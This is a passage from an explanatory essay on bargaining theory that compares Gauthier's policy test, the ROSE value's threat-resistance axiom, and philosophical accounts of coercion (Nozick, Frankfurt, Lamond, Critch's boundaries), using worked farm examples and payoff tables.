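To allow such promises, Gauthier applied the test to whole policies. A person may keep a promise to their own disadvantage if they are still better off than if they had never adopted the policy behind it. The same change also permits carrying out threats. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money by retaliating on one occasion and still be better off than if it had no such policy.

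Suppose Bob ploughs for many farmers and would get 7 from each without threats. He adopts a policy of demanding 15 and wrecking the crops of those who refuse. If eight farmers in ten pay, he earns 120 from every ten instead of 70. When someone refuses, he is still much better off than he would have been without the policy, so it is rational for him to carry out the threat. He earns more with the policy than without it as long as more than 7 farmers in 15 give in.

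Gauthier kept one firm limit, which was that a rational person can't sincerely make an *apocalyptic* threat, one so disastrous to carry out that it would outweigh everything the policy had gained. He also suggested that "in a world of fully rational persons threats might prove altogether irrational", because the rational response to someone who makes threats may be a policy of resisting them. He did not try to prove this.

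Alice's refusal must pass the same test as Bob's threats. If Bob will wreck her crop unless she pays 15, refusing leaves her 15 worse off than paying. Refusing is rational only as part of a policy that has saved her, or will save her, more than 15 elsewhere. Parfit gives a harder case, in which an islander who ignores threats refuses to hand over a coconut and so dies in an explosion. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports that Gauthier once agreed that this refusal would be rational but later revised his view. Under the 1994 test, no policy could have gained the islander enough to justify the refusal.

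Gauthier's 1994 test also works against the story of masters and slaves, because it implies that the freed slave should keep the promise to hand over 7.5 units. Keeping it leaves the slave with 2.5, compared with 0 if the slave had made no promise. Likewise, if Alice promises to pay Bob 15 after the harvest because she believes he would otherwise wreck her crop, paying leaves her 15 better off than if she had promised nothing. The later theory protects people by making threats hard to issue. But once a threat has worked, the theory gives its victim a reason to keep the bargain, unless the victim also has a policy of disowning coerced promises and is better off overall for having it.

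It also protects Alice only if she can tell that Bob is rational in Gauthier's sense. In the war of attrition that Abreu and Pearce studied, a tiny chance that Bob is truly stubborn is enough to make her give in. Bob would have to be translucent enough, in Gauthier's sense, for Alice to see when he is only pretending to be stubborn.

### What a theorem would require

Sudhölter and Zarzuelo take the reference point as given, and Diffractor assumes threat resistance as an axiom. Gauthier offers a reason that could justify such choices. He argues that if a settlement depends on someone's power to do harm, the others will abandon it when that power ends.

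We could turn this into an axiom requiring the solution to stay the same when a player loses the ability to push others below what they would have had without that player. In the tractor game, Bob's price would have to be the same with and without the harm option. If the players also split the gain equally from the starting point that remains without that option, he gets 7. The axiom is easier to connect with behaviour than threat resistance is, because it describes an agreement that would last after coercion ended. But a strategic game lists only what happens when all the players are present, so we would also have to specify what each would get without the others.

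A derivation would have to prove that rational people end up satisfying this axiom. It would need a model in which people choose which agreements they are disposed to keep, can partly read one another's dispositions, and make agreements that no court enforces. Koons's games have most of these features, but he assumes the standard of fairness and shows only that a population following it would be stable. The proof would also have to rule out stable populations that follow a coercive standard, or give a reason, acceptable to the strong as well as the weak, why people wouldn't end up in one.

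The model would also have to cover cases in which coercive power never ends, and cases in which the parties are certain to comply. Most of the theorems about the coco value and its rivals assume binding agreements. If a court will collect the 15 that Alice promised, her disposition to keep only uncoerced agreements matters only before she signs, and Gauthier's argument about what happens afterwards doesn't apply. To arrive at the ROSE value's price of 4 instead of 7, the model would need a further reason for Bob to plough the field without receiving any of the gain.

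## The main disagreement: what counts as a threat

Diffractor's threat resistance axiom covers one kind of threat, a button that a player can press at no loss to themselves and that lowers another player's utility by a fixed amount, whatever that player does. People who want bargaining to be free of threats disagree about whether an axiom should also cover harm that depends on how the victim responds, refusals to help, or harm that benefits the person who does it.

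### Harm that spares one response

A *conditional threat* is an action that harms the other party only if that party doesn't respond as the threatener wants. Suppose Bob owns a barn next to Alice's field. He can rent it out for weddings, which gives Alice 0 and Bob 10, or let her store hay in it, which gives Alice 6 and Bob 2. Alice has no decision to make. Bob prefers weddings, which also produce the higher total, so ROSE gives Alice 0 and Bob 10.

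Alice then realises that she could spread manure along the fence. This would cost her nothing and wouldn't affect the hay, but Bob would have to refund his wedding customers. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob holds weddings | Bob stores hay |
|---|---|---|
| Alice does nothing | 0, 10 | 6, 2 |
| Alice spreads manure | 0, −100 | 6, 2 |

If Alice leads, she commits to spreading manure. Bob's best selfish reply is now to store the hay, which gets him 2. The greatest total still available is 8, so she can extract 6. If Bob leads, he commits to weddings and extracts 10 as before, because Alice gains nothing by spoiling them. Averaging the two orders gives Alice 3 and Bob 7. Bob holds his weddings and pays Alice 3 not to spread manure.

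Alice would gain nothing from a button that took 110 from Bob whatever he did with the barn, because it would lower the greatest total and Bob's best selfish payoff by the same amount. The manure lowers Bob's best selfish payoff by 8 but lowers the greatest total by only 2, from 10 to 8, so Alice can extract the difference.

| What Alice can do to Bob | Alice's payoff under ROSE | Alice's payoff under the coco value |
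|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Take 110 whatever he does | 0 | 55 |
| Take 110 only if he holds weddings | 3 | 7 |

ROSE therefore gives no reward for the cruder weapon but some reward for the more selective one.

Making the manure smell worse wouldn't help Alice. Once it costs Bob 8, hay is as good for him as weddings, and he would switch to hay rather than bear any further damage. She also doesn't have to spread it every time. If weddings with manure would leave Bob with −100, a 7.3% chance of manure is enough to cost him 8 on average.

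More generally, a leader can't extract more than the best payoff the game offers them without side payments. For Alice that is 6, and she leads in only one of the two orders, so her gain can't exceed 3. Diffractor concluded that conditional threats still help the threatener under ROSE, but in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them, not how much they would hurt the other player. Even if Alice and Bob both invented every selective weapon they could, she could extract at most 6 and he could extract at most 10, which he can already do, so they would still end up with 3 and 7.

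This limit protects less when payments count as actions, which is why Bob got 17 under ROSE once he could sign a contract to wreck the crop unless Alice paid him 30.

### The same payoffs as a favour

An obvious fix would be to extend the axiom so that a costless way of hurting someone never changes the solution, even if the harm depends on what that person does. Alice would then get 0 in the barn game.

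But we can't tell from the payoffs which of her actions came first. Suppose Alice has always spread manure along the fence, so Bob has always stored hay. Only Bob has a choice, and the five-axiom rule gives Alice 6 and Bob 2. Alice then discovers that she could keep the manure away without losing anything, which would let Bob hold weddings. This is now the same as the earlier game, so the extended axiom again gives her 0, down from the 6 she got when she had no way to help Bob.

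Any rule that agrees with the five-axiom rule when only one side can act has this problem. It rewards Alice for acquiring a threat if it gives her more than 0 in the full game, and penalises her for acquiring the ability to help if it gives her less than 6. Every possible payoff has at least one of these effects, and ROSE's payoff of 3 has both. One commenter on Diffractor's proposal remarked that conditional threats are hard to distinguish from conditional rewards. In the barn game, the payoffs give no way to tell them apart.

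Someone who cares much more about threats than about favours could accept this drawback and look for a rule that gives Alice 0. In this example, we could get that result by first deleting any action that gives Alice the same payoffs as another of her actions and never gives Bob more, and then applying ROSE. But if the manure earned her an extra cent, we could no longer delete it, and her payoff would jump from 0 to 3.01. The rule would be as easy to exploit as the equilibrium fallback, which also changes abruptly when harm becomes slightly profitable.

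Diffractor left open whether a variant of ROSE could handle conditional threats better, or whether someone could prove that none can. The unpublished candidate Diffractor announced in the comments was a second attempt. The first had also turned out to be vulnerable to conditional threats.

If such a rule agrees with the five-axiom rule when only one side can act, and ignores the manure, it must take all 6 from the version of Alice who learns to keep the manure away. To show that a satisfactory rule exists, someone would have to construct one that is continuous and Pareto-optimal, gives everyone at least their maximin payoff, and ignores damage that a player can inflict at no loss to itself, however that damage depends on the victim's response. A proof that none exists would need a game for which these conditions require two different answers.

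### Refusing to help

Threat resistance also covers some behaviour that few people would call a threat, such as the baker's refusal to give away a finished loaf. Suppose the loaf is worth 6 to Alice and nothing to him. If he bins it, both get 0, just as they would if he gave it to her and then destroyed 6 of her payoff. Under the axiom, he gains nothing from being able to destroy her payoff, so he can't charge her for not binning the loaf either.

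The same reasoning is much more attractive in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, where someone could save a drowning stranger easily and without risk. If refusing to help violates no right, the rescuer could demand an exorbitant price without making a threat, at least on accounts that define threats by rights. Threat resistance leaves the rescuer with almost nothing. Most people would welcome that result, but they would want the baker to earn a living. The two cases can have identical payoffs, so the difference must lie in what the baker and the rescuer owe other people.

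How we describe a sale can matter even more than what the seller owes. In Diffractor's example, a seller values an item at 5, a buyer values it at 13, and the sale needs both signatures, so they settle on 9. If instead the seller alone decides whether to hand over the item and the buyer can only pay, the five-axiom rule puts the price just above 5.

As in the tractor deal, needing both signatures lets the seller refuse a price that would leave them better off than keeping the item. Refusing is also a conditional threat, although a mild one, because it makes the seller's help depend on the buyer's terms. ROSE lets people attach conditions to money but not to goods. When the seller alone decides, the buyer can hold back money until the item arrives, but the seller can't hold back the item until the buyer offers more, so the buyer gets all the gain.

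No rule can satisfy the five axioms, split the gain equally when a sale needs both signatures, and give the same price for both descriptions, though people who find 5 too low might want one. The five axioms require a price of 5, and the equal split requires 9. We still lack a principle for deciding which description fits a real sale. It would have to come from facts about what each side can commit to, or from an account of what each is entitled to refuse.

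### Harm that pays

Some commenters thought Diffractor was already trying to exclude too much. Diffractor had described someone who invents an action that would gain them $10 and cost the other side $100. One commenter replied that a person who finds a way to gain $10 should end up with $10, and that it is perfectly reasonable for the other side to pay them not to take the action.

The commenter's example was a burglar who could steal gold and put it to better use than its owner, though the owner could keep the burglar out. Under ROSE, the burglar gets the gold and pays the owner what it was worth to the owner, which the commenter thought was fine. Suppose the gold is worth 5 to its owner and 13 to the burglar, and guarding it is free and always works. The next table gives the price for this case and for other ways the same item could change hands.

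| How the item can change hands | Price under ROSE | Price under the coco value |
|---|---|---|
| The owner alone decides whether to hand it over | 5 | 9 |
| Both sides must agree on terms | 9 | 9 |
| The other side can try to take it, but the owner can guard it | 5 | 9 |
| The other side can take it, and the owner can't prevent this | 0 | 0 |

The commenter's verdict depends on the guard, because ROSE bases the owner's claim to the gold on how well they can defend it. Without a guard, the burglar keeps the gold and pays nothing, and ROSE treats this as an ordinary use of the burglar's options. If guarding the gold cost the owner 2, they would get only 3 for it.

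The commenter's argument also doesn't cover the manure. Spreading it earns Alice nothing, and she gains only because Bob changes what he does to avoid it. The principle that people should be paid what their own actions are worth to them justifies giving a burglar something for an unguarded item, but not paying Alice 3.

The tractor game shows how much a victim can lose when someone else profits from harming them. Suppose a rival farmer has promised Bob 12 to drive over Alice's crop. Under the five-axiom rule, Bob then gets 12 for ploughing instead of 4. Ploughing is worth only 10 to Alice, so she ends up with −2. The axiom about costless weapons doesn't protect her, because Bob doesn't have one.

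But these payoffs treat the rival's promise as a fixed part of the environment. If we include the rival as a third player, ROSE's answer depends on why the rival made the promise.

| How we treat the rival | Alice | Bob | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the game, with a fixed promise of 12 | −2 | 12 | Not counted |
| In the game, gaining nothing from a ruined crop | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| In the game, gaining 12 from a ruined crop | 2 | 4 | 4 |

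ROSE ignores a rival who gains nothing from a ruined crop, because that rival has no payoffs and no influence. Bob therefore can't raise his price by arranging a sham promise with a friend. If the rival would gain, they receive 8 in three of the six orders of initiative and nothing in the other three, an average of 4. Alice then pays 4 to the rival, who does nothing, and 4 to Bob for ploughing.

Including everyone whose money is involved therefore removes the reward for inventing profits in this example. A proof that this always happens would resolve the worry that people could disguise threats as business. It wouldn't settle whether a real profit from harming Alice should count. The commenter disagrees about that with Gauthier, whose starting point leaves out the rival's money.

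### Threats and offers need a baseline

Philosophers have argued about the same problem since Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises his view that someone coerces you out of doing something if they try to stop you by saying it will bring a consequence that makes doing it worse for you than not doing it. You must also believe them and hold back partly for that reason.

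Ordinary offers have the same structure as threats, because both make what one person does depend on what the other does. A robber and a company selling a drug you need to survive could both tell you "your money or your life". People usually distinguish threats from offers by comparing what happens if you refuse with a *baseline*, the situation you would be in without the proposal. The proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave you worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not.

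Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. In his best-known case, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip one beating if the slave does a certain task. The slave would probably be beaten otherwise, so by the first standard the proposal is an offer. But nobody ought to beat the slave, so by the moral standard it is a threat. Nozick thought that when the two standards differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers.

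Alice's manure raises the same difficulty. By the predictive standard, her proposal to stop spreading it in return for 3 is an offer if she has always spread it, but a threat if she would start only to extract money from Bob. The equilibrium fallback in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* also relies on a predictive standard, so it excludes wrecking a crop at a loss, but not an established habit or well-paid destruction.

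Michael Gorr would base the baseline on the recipient's preferences in every case. This makes far too many proposals coercive, since workers would like to be paid for nothing and customers would like free electricity. Gorr tried to limit which preferences count, for instance by excluding a wish that a shopkeeper would give goods away. But he accepted that if Jones severely disapproves of Smith's watching television, and Smith offers to stop for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones. The commenter holds nearly the opposite view, that people may charge for giving up what they enjoy. Gorr's baseline also suits bargaining badly, because both sides make proposals and each would prefer a baseline that favours them.

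Other philosophers compare the proposal with what would happen if the proposer did not intervene. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Harry Frankfurt's account, gives the example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than they expected to be, but no worse off than if the merchant had never approached them, so the merchant is only making a poorer offer. David Zimmerman adds that the comparison should exclude any interference that keeps the other side from finding something better. If an employer offers a starving islander very low wages while preventing anyone from building a boat, the offer should be compared with the islander's life after sailing home.

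On Frankfurt's account, a refusal to help can also be a threat when the recipient can't easily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid becoming much worse off, and faces an unfair price. We can't use this test to decide which options a bargaining solution should ignore, even though it might seem to separate the rescuer from the baker, because the test relies on a fair price, which the solution is supposed to determine.

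Alan Wertheimer's version has a similar drawback. He defines a threat as a proposal to leave people worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. This definition easily protects Alice's crop, but only after someone has decided that she has a right to it.

Grant Lamond does not use a baseline. On his view, a coercive threat is distinctive in that someone proposes to do something *because* it is unwelcome to the other person. The next table applies three of these tests and compares them with ROSE.

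| Proposal | Does ROSE reward it? | Worse than the expected course of events? | Worse than the proposer's absence? | Done because it is unwelcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob will wreck the crop at a loss | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob will wreck the crop for a promised 12 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The baker will bin a loaf he can't use | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alice will start spreading manure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
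| Alice will go on spreading manure, as she always has | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Lamond's test comes closest to ROSE. They differ only on the case where Alice starts spreading manure, which suggests that ROSE would need to resist conditional threats to match his idea of coercion. But no rule that uses only actions and payoffs could match his test exactly, because Alice's two proposals about manure have the same payoffs and differ only in her reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether deliberately disadvantaging someone always needs a justification, giving the example of a host who seats a social rival between two dreary bores at dinner.

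### Boundaries as a baseline

If actions and payoffs don't contain a baseline, bargaining theorists could add one. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, proposes looking for it in the boundaries that separate living things from their surroundings, such as cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders. Critch argues that these boundaries aren't entirely a matter of opinion and can help pick out the disagreement point.

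The argument begins with a weakness in the idea of a fixed disagreement point. What people get if talks fail can depend on what they did during the talks. For example, if someone makes an unacceptable threat against you in a business negotiation, you may have them arrested instead of going home. The disagreement point is fixed only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation. Many people have that protection because they can go home and mind their own business.

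To find a protected fallback, Critch asks whether a physically strong boundary already separates the parties. If not, a social convention may protect a weaker one. If there is no such convention, we can ask whether the parties would have agreed, behind a *veil of ignorance* (before knowing which position they would be in), to respect each other's boundaries.

This proposal gives sensible answers in several of the cases above. Alice's fence rules out driving over her crop, however much a rival would pay. The baker's loaf is in his shop, so he may keep it, and splitting the gain equally gives him 3. An owner whose gold is at home can sell it for 9 even without a guard, if people respect the home.

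Boundaries work less well when an effect crosses them but no person does. Alice spreads the manure on her own field, but the smell reaches Bob's barn. Braithwaite's two musicians each play at home and hear each other through the wall. Whether any of this counts as a violation depends on whether the boundary covers only land or also air and quiet. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1* asked when we should disregard a boundary, since people have drawn many of them arbitrarily or wrongly. Another suggested that the fallback might itself be the result of a bargain. If talks failed, the parties would move to a harsher conflict with tighter boundaries and bargain again there, and so on. This describes many real disputes well, but the result then depends on what each side could do at the harshest stage.

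In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch tried to make the idea precise using approximate directed *Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables between the inside and outside of a system. Once you know their values, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. A definition like this might determine where Bob's barn ends, but not whether the smell of manure is a violation or just part of living next to a farm.

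The veil of ignorance is more promising, but only for some cases. It doesn't help in the barn game, where every Pareto-optimal rule produces a total of 10. If Alice and Bob each had an equal chance of being either party, both would expect 5 under any of these rules, so they would have no reason to prefer one baseline to another.

The choice matters once people can prepare for the bargaining. Suppose the baker's ingredients cost 1. If he expects to get nothing for a finished loaf, he won't bake it without a contract, but if he expects 3, he will. If Bob spends 1 on a weapon only to raise his price, the total falls by 1. Behind the veil, people would therefore want to reward baking but not weapons. This distinguishes the baker from the blackmailer without assuming that either has rights, which threat resistance can't do.

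However, under the argument from behind the veil, the smell of manure counts as a threat only if Alice would go to some trouble to produce it. The argument also doesn't cover powers that people already have. Koons found the same gap in the argument that coercion is wasteful. Finally, it applies only to people who have agreed to reason from behind the veil. Bob knows that he owns the tractor, and if he could profit by threatening Alice, he would have to give up that profit to accept the result.

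A theorem using boundaries would need a game that specifies each player's protected fallback as well as the actions and payoffs. Its axiom against threats could then require that the solution stay the same when a player loses an action that would push another player below their fallback. Sudhölter and Zarzuelo's work on reference points shows how a formula might follow once the fallbacks are known. To derive the fallbacks as well, someone would have to prove that rational agents who know their own strengths would settle on the same ones. A single model in which these agents could just as well settle on fallbacks that permit coercion would show that rationality alone doesn't determine what counts as a threat.
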